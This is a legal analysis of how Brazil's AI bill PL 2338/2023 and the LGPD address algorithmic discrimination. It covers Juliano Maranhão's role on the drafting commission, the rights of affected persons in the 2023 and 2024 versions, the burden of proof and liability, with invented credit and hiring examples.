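# Juliano Maranhão on algorithmic discrimination and fundamental rights in Brazil's AI bill

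## Who is Juliano Maranhão, and what is Brazil's AI bill?

Juliano Souza de Albuquerque Maranhão is a Brazilian legal scholar who teaches law at the University of São Paulo and works on the regulation of artificial intelligence. He holds posts at two research institutes, Lawgorithm, which studies AI and law, and Legal Grounds, which works on digital media law. He also holds a post at the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, the field's scholarly society. In 2022 the Brazilian Senate appointed him to its Commission of Jurists, a group of legal experts asked to draft a general law on AI. The draft became PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, or bill), which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. Maranhão later criticised the regulatory model of the bill he had helped to prepare.

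One of the harms the bill addresses is algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified disadvantage to a person or group that results from the use of an automated system. It can occur even when no programmer is prejudiced. Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation based in Chile, gave the commission an example at a hearing in May 2022, according to the verbatim record, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). A Chilean system called Alerta Niñez uses a database of families in social programmes to predict which children are vulnerable, so that the state can step in. Children of rich families are not in the database, so the system cannot flag them, whatever happens at home, and the extra surveillance falls on groups that were already marginalised.

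### Three earlier bills and a commission

Congress already had three AI bills before it: PL 5051/2019, PL 21/2020 and PL 872/2021. The president of the Senate set up the commission on 17 February 2022 to prepare a substitute, a single text that could replace all three. Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the commission's final report, lists Maranhão among the eighteen members. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur, the member responsible for the text. The commission held public hearings and an international seminar, took written contributions, and surveyed the authorities that deal with AI in 31 OECD countries.

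Several speakers at the hearings thought the three bills too weak. Tarcízio Silva, a researcher on algorithmic racism, objected to an article that treated technology as neutral, and asked for a more binding text. Alexandre Pacheco da Silva, a law professor at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in São Paulo, argued that a law made mostly of principles gives developers little reason to pay for tools that detect bias, and that a young company has every reason to spend the money on improving its product instead. The commission's draft went well beyond principles, though the hearings alone cannot show whose arguments led to that.

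### Who did what at the hearings

The commission spent most of 12 May 2022 on the risks of AI and their remedies, in three panels. Danilo Doneda, a data protection scholar and member of the commission, moderated the first, on bias and discrimination. He opened by saying that AI tools can worsen existing inequality, and that finding ways to correct this was one of the main reasons the commission existed. Maranhão moderated the second panel, on what the programme called the attributes of reliable sociotechnical design: security, accuracy, transparency, traceability and monitoring. Claudia Lima Marques and Clara Iglesias Keller took the afternoon panel, on rights and duties, which included the correction of bias. Maranhão therefore moderated neither of the panels closest to the subject of this report, discrimination and the rights of the people it harms.

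Estela Aranha, another member of the commission, raised a legal question with Doneda's panel. She said that ordinary credit decisions rest on something the applicant did, whereas an algorithm uses correlations to put the applicant in a group and refuses credit because of the group's features, with no fact in the applicant's own life to justify the refusal. Anti-discrimination law forbids decisions made for certain reasons, but nobody may know the reason for an automated decision. Aranha also doubted that the usual technical corrections for bias go far enough. In her view they aim at formal equality (the same treatment for everyone), while the equality that fundamental rights call for may require some deliberate bias in favour of disadvantaged groups. The sound failed before the panellists could answer, and Cueva asked them to reply in writing.

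Maranhão then opened his own panel. He named three risks that earlier sessions had covered: discrimination, threats to privacy, and errors in automated decisions. He then turned to the measures that international bodies had developed against such risks. He called these measures sociotechnical because they concern the organisation and the people around a system as well as the software. He described accuracy as mapping and reducing errors, both false positives and false negatives, and traceability as keeping a record of the decisions that matter during development. He wanted the speakers to list the main measures and advise on how a law could get developers and users of AI to commit to them.

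Maranhão returned to bias when he questioned Diogo Cortiz, a professor at the Catholic University of São Paulo. Cortiz had argued that "artificial intelligence" covers techniques too different for one set of rules, and that a test for bias which works on images may fail on language. Maranhão asked whether this meant that general standards were not viable. His examples were ISO 24027, an international technical standard on bias in AI, ISO 38507, on the governance of AI within organisations, and an ethics certification programme run by the engineers' association IEEE. Cortiz answered that a general framework would have to stay broad and might end up looking much like the lists of principles that companies already publish. If so, general standards alone may not be enough to deal with discrimination.

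The other exchange that bears on discrimination was with Pacheco da Silva, who wanted developers to keep compulsory records of training data, tests and steps against bias. He said such records could later be used in disputes over whether a decision was lawful, and could count in favour of a developer who had taken care. Maranhão pointed to article 20 of the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law (Law 13.709 of 2018), which deals with automated decisions. He described its first paragraph as simply setting explanation and trade secrecy against each other. Pacheco da Silva replied that an AI law should go further. Article 20 does not cover information on whether a company tested its system or tried to reduce bias, he said, and a later auditor may find that nobody kept it.

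When Nina da Hora, a computer scientist, said that regulation could reduce algorithmic racism but not end it, Maranhão thanked her and turned to a different part of her talk, the need to bring ordinary citizens into the debate. He closed by asking the whole panel whether the statute itself should contain governance measures or leave them for self-regulatory bodies and the authorities of each sector to define. He also asked how detailed the measures should be if the statute did contain them.

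Maranhão did not state a view in that session on how the law should treat bias. This is weak evidence of his views, because he was there as moderator to ask questions and the commission had assigned rights to another panel. Still, his questions tended to be about standards, documentation and the division of work between regulators, and none were about what a person who had suffered discrimination could claim in court.

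### From the final report to the Chamber

The commission delivered its report on 6 December 2022 and dedicated it to Doneda, who had died. In the explanatory statement, the members denied that a country must choose between protecting fundamental rights and encouraging innovation. They also refused to treat the draft as a transplant of foreign law. They wrote that Brazil has its own structural inequalities, with racism central among them, and that the draft therefore gives particular weight to vulnerable groups. They presented the text as the joint work of all eighteen members. The statement does not link any particular clause to Maranhão, and his signature on the whole is weak evidence of his view of any single part.

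Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024. In the Chamber of Deputies, the bill went to a special committee with Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba, as rapporteur. The rapporteur writes the version that the other deputies vote on.

That version was slow to arrive. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro's report was unfinished, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Motta also made progress conditional on talks with the Senate, Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The condition makes sense because, under Brazilian procedure, the Chamber's amendments to a bill that began in the Senate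 go back to the Senate, which could undo changes it had not agreed to.

By mid-July the vote had slipped until after the October general elections, which left companies in a regulatory vacuum, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, during the campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). On 1 October, the Senate's news service, Senado Notícias, reported in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) that the Chamber was discussing the bill together with 37 attached proposals.

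The elections ended with a runoff on 25 October. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026), an article about the payments that AI developers would owe to rights holders, reports that the bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November. The Rio Times' early December article, *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026), is about a separate measure that could place Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special antitrust rules. According to the latest reporting, one house has approved PL 2338/2023, but it is not yet law, and the deputies can still change any of its clauses.

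### What counts as discrimination

The commission put its definitions in article 4 of the draft that became the 2023 bill. They follow the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has the rank of a constitutional amendment in Brazil. The general definition of discrimination covers any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference, in public or private life, whose purpose or effect is to cancel or restrict someone's equal enjoyment of legal rights because of personal characteristics "such as" race, colour or ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, age, disability, religion, political opinion, geographic origin and socioeconomic class. The words "such as" mean that other characteristics can also count. Because a discriminatory effect is enough, a claimant does not have to show intent to discriminate.

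Article 4 has no separate clause for direct discrimination, although the commission used the term elsewhere in the draft. In ordinary legal usage, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. For example, a hiring program discriminates directly if it takes the applicant's sex as an input and gives women lower scores because of it.

The bill has a separate clause on indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule, practice or criterion that looks neutral can put members of a specific group at a disadvantage. For example, a lender's system might lower the score of everyone who lives in certain postcodes, where most residents are Black. Black applicants would then be refused loans at a higher rate, even though the system contains no data on race. Most of the cases Aranha had in mind at the hearing would count as indirect discrimination, since a system that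 sorts people by correlation can find a stand-in for almost any trait.

Under an exception in the clause, a neutral criterion with unequal results is not indirect discrimination if it has some objective or justification that is "reasonable and legitimate" in light of the right to equality and the other fundamental rights. A fire service that uses software to rank recruits on a lifting test will probably reject more women than men, but the test may well be allowed if firefighters really do have to carry people out of buildings. The lender in the other example would need a comparable justification for using postcodes. Postcodes help to predict default, which is a reason to use them, but it is harder to decide whether that reason is legitimate in light of equality, and article 4 contains no formula for deciding it. The definition's practical effect therefore depends largely on how strictly judges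 and regulators interpret "reasonable" and "legitimate".

### Rights and risk

The bill combines two approaches to regulating AI, and Maranhão's later criticism concerns the balance between them. A rights-based approach starts from individual rights that affected persons hold. An individual right (*direito subjetivo*) is a legal claim that a particular person can enforce against someone else. An affected person is anyone on whom a system's decision, prediction or recommendation has an effect, whether or not that person uses the system. For example, a rejected loan applicant is affected by the bank's software and could demand that the bank explain its refusal.

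A risk-based approach sets duties for developers and users of AI according to how dangerous a use is. The bank would have to assess and document its scoring system because credit is a sensitive field. A regulator would enforce this duty even if no customer complained, whereas an individual right is enforced only when someone invokes it.

The commission's stated aim, in the Senado Federal report, was to reconcile a risk-based approach with a rights-based regulatory model, and the draft's structure reflects this. The second chapter gives people affected by AI systems some rights in every interaction and stronger ones when a decision has legal or other significant effects. The third requires suppliers to classify every system by risk before it reaches the market. It lists recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk uses, which the bill allows but subjects to heavier duties. The bank in the example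 would therefore have duties to both the applicant and the regulator over the same refusal.

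## What rights against discriminatory AI would the bill create?

A refused loan applicant's rights against the bank would depend on which version of the bill becomes law. The 2023 text gives the applicant a right to an explanation. The version the Senate passed in 2024 limits that right to high-risk systems and no longer lists credit scoring among them. Both versions include a right to non-discrimination, but they word it differently.

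### The rights in the 2023 text

Rodrigo Pacheco's *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the bill as introduced, lists six rights of affected persons in article 5: prior information, explanation, contestation, human participation, non-discrimination with correction of bias, and privacy. Under article 6, people can enforce them before administrative bodies or in court, individually or collectively.

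Under Article 7, before anyone contracts for or uses a system, the affected person should learn that the interaction and the decision are automated, what the system is for, who operates it, which categories of personal data it uses, and what the operator has done to prevent discrimination. Article 8 adds a right to a free explanation on request. The company has fifteen days to provide it and can extend that deadline once by another fifteen. The explanation must include the main factors behind the decision, the data and their source, and how far the system contributed to the result.

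The rights to contest a decision (article 9) and to ask for human intervention (article 10) apply only to decisions that have relevant legal effects or significantly affect the person's interests, so they would cover a job rejection but not a film recommendation. Article 9 expressly covers discriminatory or unreasonable inferences, including those that use data unsuited to the purpose, rely on statistically unreliable methods, or fail to take proper account of the individual. This last kind is close to the problem Estela Aranha raised at the hearing, where a lender refuses someone because of the features of a group.

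If a company proves that human review is impossible, it does not have to provide it, but it must re-examine the decision in some other effective way. Article 11 requires a human to make the final choice when a decision is hard to reverse or could endanger life or physical safety.

### Article 12

Article 12 gives affected persons a right to fair and equal treatment and forbids implementing or using AI systems that may lead to "direct, indirect, illegal or abusive" discrimination. It gives two examples. The first is discrimination through sensitive personal data, or through a disproportionate impact linked to personal characteristics. The characteristics listed are the same as in article 4's general definition, from race and gender to socioeconomic class, and neither list is exhaustive. The second is putting members of a specific group at a disadvantage, or making their vulnerability worse,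 even through criteria that look neutral. This example isn't limited to listed characteristics, so it might protect people with no credit history.

The ban covers systems that *may* discriminate, so it can apply before any harm occurs. Taken literally, it would cover nearly every hiring or credit model, because hardly any developer could show that discrimination is impossible. Article 12 sets no threshold, so a court would have to decide how likely the discrimination must be.

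The last paragraph of the article allows a system to differentiate between individuals or groups on the same terms as in the definition of indirect discrimination, except that the objective or justification must also be "demonstrated". The added word suggests that a company cannot just assert a business reason. The exception is also broader than the one in the definition, because it applies to the whole ban, including direct discrimination. That makes sense for a diagnostic program that uses the patient's sex because a disease looks different in women, or for a recruitment program that favours Black candidates to make up for past exclusion. But under this wording an employer could also try to justify a filter that openly scores women lower.

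The heading above article 12 refers to the correction of bias, but the article gives affected people no procedure for it, no deadline, and no test of when a bias counts as corrected. The nearest provisions are in the governance chapter. Article 19 requires every supplier and operator to manage data to prevent bias, and article 20 adds corrective measures for high-risk systems.

### What the Senate changed

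The bill drew nearly 200 amendments and cleared its Senate committee after the party blocs reached an agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The resulting text divides the rights by risk, with article 5 now containing those that apply whatever the risk and article 6 those against high-risk systems. *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), a submission to the Chamber by the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, reprints these two main articles.

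| Right | 2023 text | Text the Senate passed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Every system (arts. 5, 7) | Every system except those used only for cybersecurity and cyberdefence (art. 5) |
| Privacy and data protection | Every system (art. 5) | Every system (art. 5) |
| Non-discrimination and correction of bias | Every system (arts. 5, 12) | Every system (art. 5) |
| Explanation | Every system (arts. 5, 8) | High-risk systems (art. 6) |
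| Contestation and review | Any system, if the decision has legal or other significant effects (arts. 5, 9) | High-risk systems (art. 6) |
| Human involvement | Any system, if the decision has legal or other significant effects (arts. 5, 10) | High-risk systems, as human review (art. 6) |

To contest a decision under the 2023 text, a person had to point to its effect on them. The Senate's text instead requires them to show that the software belongs to a legal category, even though the company knows far more about the software than they do.

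One argument for the change is that proportionate rules do not hold back innovation. CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, makes this argument in a 2026 technical note supporting heavier duties for riskier systems. CGI.br also observes that an ordinary system, neither high-risk nor generative nor general-purpose, would only have to respect rights already in other laws. If that is correct, most of what the bill adds for affected people is in article 6 and depends on the system being classified as high-risk.

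The right to non-discrimination still applies to every system, but the Senate reworded it. The 2023 text referred to correcting "direct, indirect, illegal or abusive" bias, so any one of the four seemed to be enough. The 2024 text gives people a right to freedom from "unlawful or abusive" discrimination. It also gives them a right to have bias corrected, whether direct or indirect, but only if it is "illegal or abusive". This may change little in practice, since article 12 already allowed justified differences. It could matter a good deal if judges take "illegal" to mean that another statute must already forbid the practice.

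The consumer organisation Idec had asked for a specific right of this kind in *Análise do substitutivo ao PL 2338/23* (2024), in nearly the same words as the final text. The Senate's version extends the rights to affected groups as well as affected persons, which suits discrimination better than a purely individual right. In *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (2024), Data Privacy Brasil judged that the bill still protected fundamental rights.

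The Chamber of Deputies has not passed its own version. CGI.br's note is still based on the Senate's articles, and slides on the Chamber's website give the article 5 rights in the Senate's wording.

### What the LGPD already gives

Some of these rights already exist. The LGPD lists non-discrimination among its principles and forbids processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes, and the Senate used the same two adjectives in the bill. In *Contribuições e limites da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, Almada and Maranhão (2023) examine what the LGPD can do about AI, but they base their argument on the principle of prevention, which requires whoever processes personal data to take steps to avoid harm.

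The starting point is article 20 of the LGPD, which lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing of their personal data, including decisions that define their professional or credit profile. They can also ask for an explanation. If the company withholds it as a trade secret, the data protection authority, ANPD, may audit the system for discrimination.

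Almada and Maranhão compare Brazil's right to review of automated decisions with article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which European courts and authorities tend to treat as a prohibition on certain automated decisions. Brazilian law implicitly permits such decisions and allows people to seek review afterwards. The Brazilian right is broader in that it covers decisions affecting any legally protected interest, whereas the European rule requires legal or similarly significant effects. It is also weaker, because the reviewer need not be human. Congress tried to require a human reviewer, but the president vetoed the clause, saying it threatened some business models, and the vote to override the veto fell short of an absolute majority.

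The article uses the example of a program that screens CVs to show what review adds to the older right to correct one's data. The program may have all the facts about an applicant right and still treat her wrongly. Stopping her application is an action, which can be lawful or unlawful but not true or false. Correcting the data would do little for her, but a review could reverse the outcome.

Maranhão and his co-authors also describe limits of article 20. It does not cover decisions that a human makes using a machine's recommendations. Because it protects individual data subjects, it does not address the collective side of algorithmic discrimination. People also cannot request a review of a decision they do not know about.

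They argue that article 46 of the LGPD, which requires technical and administrative measures against improper processing from the design stage onwards, can close part of this gap. Read together with the principle of prevention, it obliges companies to look for discriminatory patterns and reduce them, even where a human makes the final decision and nobody has complained. The drawback is that companies then weigh fundamental rights themselves. For instance, a company may need more personal data to find out whether a system is biased, while privacy-friendly design involves collecting less.

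ANPD could guide these choices. Almada and Maranhão think it could require human review wherever automated review does not yet work. But ANPD cannot change the statute, and it can audit under article 20 only when a company invokes secrecy.

They conclude that data protection law is necessary but not sufficient, and that their proposals cannot replace AI-specific rules such as those in the commission's draft. They leave for later work whether the draft fills the gaps they found. In the article, Maranhão therefore accepts the need for an AI law but does not endorse the draft's list of rights.

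### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a job through a company's website. A program scores the CVs and discards the lower half before a recruiter reads any. It takes points off for gaps in employment, which more women than men have because of childcare. She gets a standard rejection email and doesn't know a program was involved.

The right to information should have let the applicant know about the AI filter before she applied. Article 7 of the 2023 text covers automated decisions as well as automated interactions. The Senate's article 5 mentions only "interactions" with AI systems, so the company could argue that she interacted with a web form and not with the filter behind it. Under either version, she must request an explanation, contest the decision or ask for a review herself, and she has no reason to do so if the company doesn't disclose the filter. Article 20 of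 the LGPD has the same weakness. Somebody else would then have to find the filter. The 2023 text requires the regulator to check that companies disclose the article 7 information, and an organisation could bring a collective claim.

Suppose a former employee tells her about the filter. The 2023 text entitles her to an explanation, whatever the filter's risk class. Under the Senate's text, she has to show that the filter is high-risk. The 2023 list of high-risk systems included hiring filters, but the Senate's text exempts a system that serves as "intermediary technology" without influencing the outcome. That exemption should not cover a filter that rejects half the CVs, though a company whose program only ranks candidates for a recruiter would have a stronger argument for it. Article 20 of the LGPD would also help her, because no human took part in the rejection. It might not apply if a recruiter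 had looked at her score before rejecting her.

A woman asks about her score and learns that an eighteen-month gap lowered it. The explanation is accurate and looks neutral. To recognise indirect discrimination, she needs to know how women fared compared with men, but article 8 entitles her only to information about her own case. For high-risk systems, the 2023 text requires an impact assessment that records tests for discriminatory effects, but only its conclusions are public, and they need not include rejection rates by sex.

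She can still contest the decision. Under article 9 of the 2023 text, she could argue that the program drew a conclusion from the gap without considering her own circumstances. She would not need statistics about other women to make that argument. A human reviewer might reinstate her application or might reach the same result, as Almada and Maranhão point out about review in general. In either case, the company may have filled the job before the review ends.

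Article 12 would let her challenge the criterion itself. The company would have to demonstrate a legitimate reason for penalising gaps in employment, but it would still be unclear how much she must prove first.

### Proposals to change the rights

Neither CGI.br nor Data Privacy Brasil asks the Chamber to restore the 2023 wording on discrimination. CGI.br proposes no change to articles 5 and 6. It concentrates on the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and therefore who holds the rights in article 6.

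Under article 12 of the Senate's text, which is unrelated to the old article 12, a company "may" assess the risk of its system before putting it to use. CGI.br wants the assessment to be mandatory, with a simpler procedure for smaller companies and low-impact systems. It sees a contradiction in a risk-based law that makes risk assessment optional.

CGI.br also wants credit scoring on the high-risk list, as Idec did in 2024. Credit bureaus such as Serasa score the whole population, and one Serasa product sorted people into groups with names like "undisciplined consumers". CGI.br argues that without the high-risk label, people could not demand an explanation or show that a generalisation about their group does not fit them. This argument somewhat overstates the gap, because article 20 of the LGPD already covers automated decisions about credit profiles.

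Data Privacy Brasil proposes adding new rights, of which the most useful to a rejected job applicant is the right to take part in the impact assessment of high-risk systems. Civil society organisations could exercise this right on behalf of those affected. The assessment would have to identify risks to vulnerable groups, as defined in the proposal, and the company would have to invite those groups to participate. An organisation could then ask how a hiring filter treats women before the company rejects anyone, even if no applicant knows the filter exists. Data Privacy Brasil also proposes that sectoral regulators provide ways to correct biased data, which would supply some of the procedure missing from the right to correction.

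Its other additions to article 5 are a right not to suffer abusive manipulation by AI and a right to object to the use of one's personal data for training. The right to object could make bias harder to correct. If many members of a minority withdrew their data, developers would have less data for making a system accurate for that group.

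## Who has to prove that an AI system discriminated?

Like the rejected job applicant, a refused loan applicant who sues lacks the figures that would show how the system treats different groups, because the company holds them. Caitlin Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, gives the example of a credit system that keeps refusing loans to people of one ethnic origin. Each refusal is a small injury that is hard to attribute to anyone, and the harm looks serious only when someone adds up the refusals.

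The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence on a point is missing or evenly balanced. Under article 373 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure, the claimant must by default prove the facts that give rise to her right, and the defendant must prove any fact that blocks, changes or ends it. A judge may distribute the burden differently, giving reasons, if one side would find the proof excessively difficult or the other could get it more easily.

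### Four things to prove

Suppose a lender's system scores applicants partly by postcode. In this invented example, 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people apply, and the lender approves 60% of the white applicants and 42% of the Black applicants. The approval rate for Black applicants is 0.70 times the rate for white applicants. A rejected Black applicant decides to sue.

She first needs to show a disadvantage. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap of 18 percentage points, so the totals would be good evidence if she had them. The 2023 text sets no ratio at which a disadvantage begins to count.

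The second point is the causal link, meaning whether the postcodes produced the gap and whether they caused this applicant's refusal. The lender refused 580 Black applicants. At the white approval rate it would still have refused 400 of them, and the totals do not show which 400. But the lender can run the system again without postcodes. If approvals of Black applicants then rose to 540 while approvals of white applicants stayed at 600, postcodes would account for 120 of the 180-approval gap. The lender could check in seconds whether the claimant was one of the 120, but she cannot run that test herself.

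The third point is the lack of justification. The lender will probably answer that postcodes help to predict default. Again, only the lender's data can show how much they help and whether some other variable would serve the same purpose with less effect on Black applicants.

Finally, the case may depend on fault, meaning intent or carelessness. The lender might never have compared approval rates by race, or it might have seen the gap and left the system unchanged. Under strict liability, the applicant would not need to prove fault.

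### The 2023 text

Article 27 of the bill Pacheco introduced requires a supplier or operator to compensate in full for any harm its system causes, whether financial or moral, individual or collective, and however autonomous the system is. For high-risk systems, and those in the "excessive risk" class above them, liability is strict, and each company is liable according to its part in the harm. For all other systems, the court presumes fault and reverses the burden of proof in the victim's favour.

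Credit scoring is on the 2023 list of high-risk uses, so the refused applicant would not have to prove that the lender was careless. She would still have to prove the disadvantage and the causal link, because article 27 expressly reverses the burden of proof only for systems outside the high-risk class. Read literally, the article could give someone harmed by a less dangerous system more help with causation than it gives her. It is hard to see why the commission would have wanted that. A court could avoid this result by limiting the reversal to fault, but then article 27 would not help anyone prove the causal link.

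The 2023 text is clearer about justification, because the word "demonstrated" in its article 12 suggests that the lender must prove a legitimate reason. Article 28 adds general defences that let a company avoid liability if it proves that it did not release, use or profit from the system, or that the harm came entirely from the victim, a third party or an outside event beyond its control.

The bill also makes it more likely that the evidence exists. Article 20 requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, partly so that someone can check the systems for discriminatory potential. A court-appointed expert could work from those logs, though the lender may never have recorded its applicants' race.

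Mulholland defends the two-tier scheme of strict liability and presumed fault because, in her view, it gave companies a reason to assess risks and document their decisions before any harm occurred. This argument works better for presumed fault, which a company can rebut with records of the care it took. Under strict liability, a lender has an incentive to avoid harm, but it must pay even if its records show that it was careful.

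### The Senate's rule

The Senate dropped the two tiers. Articles 35 and 36 of the text it passed, which Mulholland quotes, apply the Consumer Code to harm in consumer relations, and the Civil Code and special laws to other harm. Under article 36, a judge decides which liability regime applies by considering the system's autonomy and degree of risk, who the parties are, and whether another law already has a regime for them.

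Under Article 37, the judge "shall reverse" (*inverterá*) the burden of proof if the victim is *hipossuficiente*, meaning too weak in resources or information to prove the case. The judge must also reverse it if the way the AI system works makes it excessively onerous for the victim to prove the requirements of civil liability.

Existing laws mostly let the judge decide whether to reverse the burden of proof. Under article 42 of the LGPD, a judge "may" reverse it in favour of a data subject whose allegation is plausible, who is poorly placed to produce evidence, or for whom producing it would be excessively onerous. The Consumer Code also leaves reversal to the judge's assessment. Under article 37 of the AI bill, a judge who finds that either condition is met must reverse the burden, although that finding still requires judgement.

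Mulholland calls article 37 an advance, but an incomplete one because it has no criteria for how opaque a system must be or how difficult the proof must be. She expects victims with access to technical experts to persuade judges more easily, which would reproduce in court the inequality the rule is meant to correct. She considers the Senate's chapter as a whole a step backwards from the commission's draft because it leaves judges to work out the standards case by case. She also cites Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, who take the opposite view that new technical questions do not necessarily need new legal solutions.

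The Senate's text may be better for the refused loan applicant on proof alone. Article 37 applies regardless of risk class, so it would help her even though the Senate took credit scoring off the high-risk list and thereby removed her right to an explanation under the bill. The article also refers to the requirements of civil liability in general, which include harm and causation as well as fault. The loss of strict liability would matter less to her than it seems, because Brazilian courts treat banks as suppliers under the Consumer Code, which does not require fault for liability over defective services.

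The table shows who would have the burden of proof in the credit case. The first column shows the general rule, without the Consumer Code.

| Point | General civil rules | 2023 text | Text the Senate passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantage | Applicant | Applicant | Lender, if an article 37 condition applies; otherwise applicant |
| Causal link | Applicant | Applicant | Lender, if an article 37 condition applies; otherwise applicant |
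| Justification | Probably lender, as a defence | Lender | Probably lender, as a defence |
| Fault | Applicant | No proof needed | No proof needed under the Consumer Code |

Judges would keep their existing powers to shift the burden of proof under both versions, so "applicant" in the table means who bears the burden at the start. The 2023 text expressly keeps the Consumer Code for consumer cases, where the applicant could ask the judge to reverse the burden under that code.

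A rejected job applicant is in a different position because she is not the employer's customer. The 2023 text would make the employer strictly liable, since it lists hiring as high-risk. Under the Senate's text, she might have to rely on a regime that requires fault. Article 37 could then require the employer to prove that it was careful, but if it succeeded, it would not have to pay.

### What a reversal would do

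If the judge reverses the burden of proof in the credit case, the lender has to show either that Black applicants were at no disadvantage or that the postcodes did not cause this applicant's refusal. It can test whether the postcodes caused the refusal by rerunning her application without them. If she is still refused, her individual claim for the lost loan probably fails, even though the gap between the groups remains. An organisation suing over the collective harm would not need to identify the 120 people.

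The lender may reply that it has no data on race and so cannot compare the groups. If the burden of proof is on the lender, it loses on that point, which gives lenders a reason to measure differences between groups. The Code of Civil Procedure gives judges a general power to shift the burden, but not onto a party that could not possibly meet it. Article 37 has no such limit, so a lender that had avoided collecting sensitive data for privacy reasons could fairly complain.

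Mulholland discusses going further and having the court presume the causal link. The victim proves that she suffered harm and that the defendant's activity created a risk of that kind of harm, and the court can then infer the causal link from statistical probability. In the invented case, postcodes made the difference for 120 of the 580 refused Black applicants, or about one in five. If the lender could not rebut the presumption, it would therefore have to compensate many people who would have been refused anyway. A rebuttable presumption would have the same effect as reversing the burden of proof on causation, and the lender could defeat it with the same test.

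Courts can also obtain the evidence without either device, by ordering a technical test themselves. Mulholland describes a 2024 case in which a professional announcer alleged that a shopping centre's advertisement, made with an AI voice tool, had used his voice without permission. The first judge dismissed the claim because the voice was AI-generated. The São Paulo Court of Justice annulled that judgment and ordered an expert to compare the voices. Mulholland takes the case as support for an express reversal of the burden of proof, since the announcer could hardly prove that his voice was in the training data. In the credit case, an expert could similarly rerun the scoring without postcodes. But someone has to persuade the judge to order the test and, in many cases, pay for it.

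### Maranhão on liability and proof

Maranhão signed the commission's joint draft, which included article 27, but his signature does not show what he thought of strict liability or of reversing the burden of proof. Doneda presided over the commission's separate panel on liability regimes on 13 May 2022, according to the minutes (Senado Federal, 2022).

Maranhão had a chance to comment on the finished text at a Senate hearing on 17 October 2023, recorded in Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). Laura Schertel Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, spoke first. She discussed discriminatory hiring software and wrongful arrests through facial recognition, and insisted that responsibility must always fall on a person or a company, never on the system. Maranhão spoke about generative AI and investment, and did not discuss discrimination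 or the burden of proof.

Maranhão came close to discussing liability when he said that generative AI could affect how the law defines the relationship between suppliers, operators and users, though he did not consider this a crucial issue. That relationship matters in discrimination claims because a lender may buy its scoring model from another company, and the 2023 text divides liability according to each one's part in the harm. But he was choosing priorities for a ten-minute speech, so the remark is weak evidence of his view on who should compensate victims.

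His article with Almada on the LGPD is more directly about discrimination, but its proposals concern prevention and the review of decisions.

Maranhão's firmest text on evidence is *Proposta para aperfeiçoamento do Substitutivo ao PL 21/20*, a set of clauses that he, Vainzof and four colleagues drafted for PL 21/2020, one of the earlier AI bills. The proposal has no rule on civil liability and takes no position on reversing the burden of proof. His 2023 speech takes no position on reversal either. Both texts are about other subjects, so the omission is poor evidence that he opposes reversal.

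### A seal as evidence

The relevant clause covers systems that are not high-risk. Anyone who uses such a system must adopt technical and organisational measures to manage its risks. If a company voluntarily joins a validated code of conduct or obtains a validated seal of good practice, this counts as evidence that it has put in place the governance measures the seal covers. The clause appears to cite the wrong article for validation, since the provisions on recognising codes and seals are in a later chapter. Under that chapter, which is mainly about high-risk systems, the authorities must also promote third-party certification and seals as proof of compliance with the law.

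Maranhão and colleagues did not list high-risk uses. A statute or a regulator would designate them, so credit scoring may or may not be one. Suppose neither has designated it, and the lender holds a seal that covers data governance and bias testing. If an applicant sued, the lender would present the seal as evidence that it had tested for bias. She could still challenge that evidence, for instance with a former employee's testimony that the lender ignored the results. Under the clause, the seal is evidence only of the measures it covers, and it is not conclusive.

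How much the seal helps the lender depends on the liability rule. If the applicant has to prove fault, the seal makes this harder, because she must show that a company certified as careful was careless. If the court presumes fault, as in the lower tier of the 2023 text, the lender can use the seal to rebut the presumption. Under strict liability, the seal should not affect whether the lender is liable, because care is not a defence.

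The main objection is that good process does not show a fair outcome. The lender could have trained its staff, documented its data and tested the system on schedule, and still have approved 600 white applicants and 420 Black ones. The seal would accurately certify these measures but would not explain the gap. Under the 2023 text's definition, a discriminatory effect is enough to establish discrimination, so the seal could not refute the claim that the system discriminated. A judge might still treat it as a refutation, especially if the applicant had no figures of her own.

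A better seal could answer part of the objection. The proposal requires codes of conduct to contain technical specifications for non-discrimination, and a code could limit differences in approval rates or require lenders to look for less harmful variables. The seal would then provide some evidence about outcomes, at least at the time of the audit. That evidence would weaken if the lender later changed the model or received a different mix of applicants. The audit file might also help the applicant, since it could contain the group comparison she lacks, but the clause does not require the lender to disclose it.

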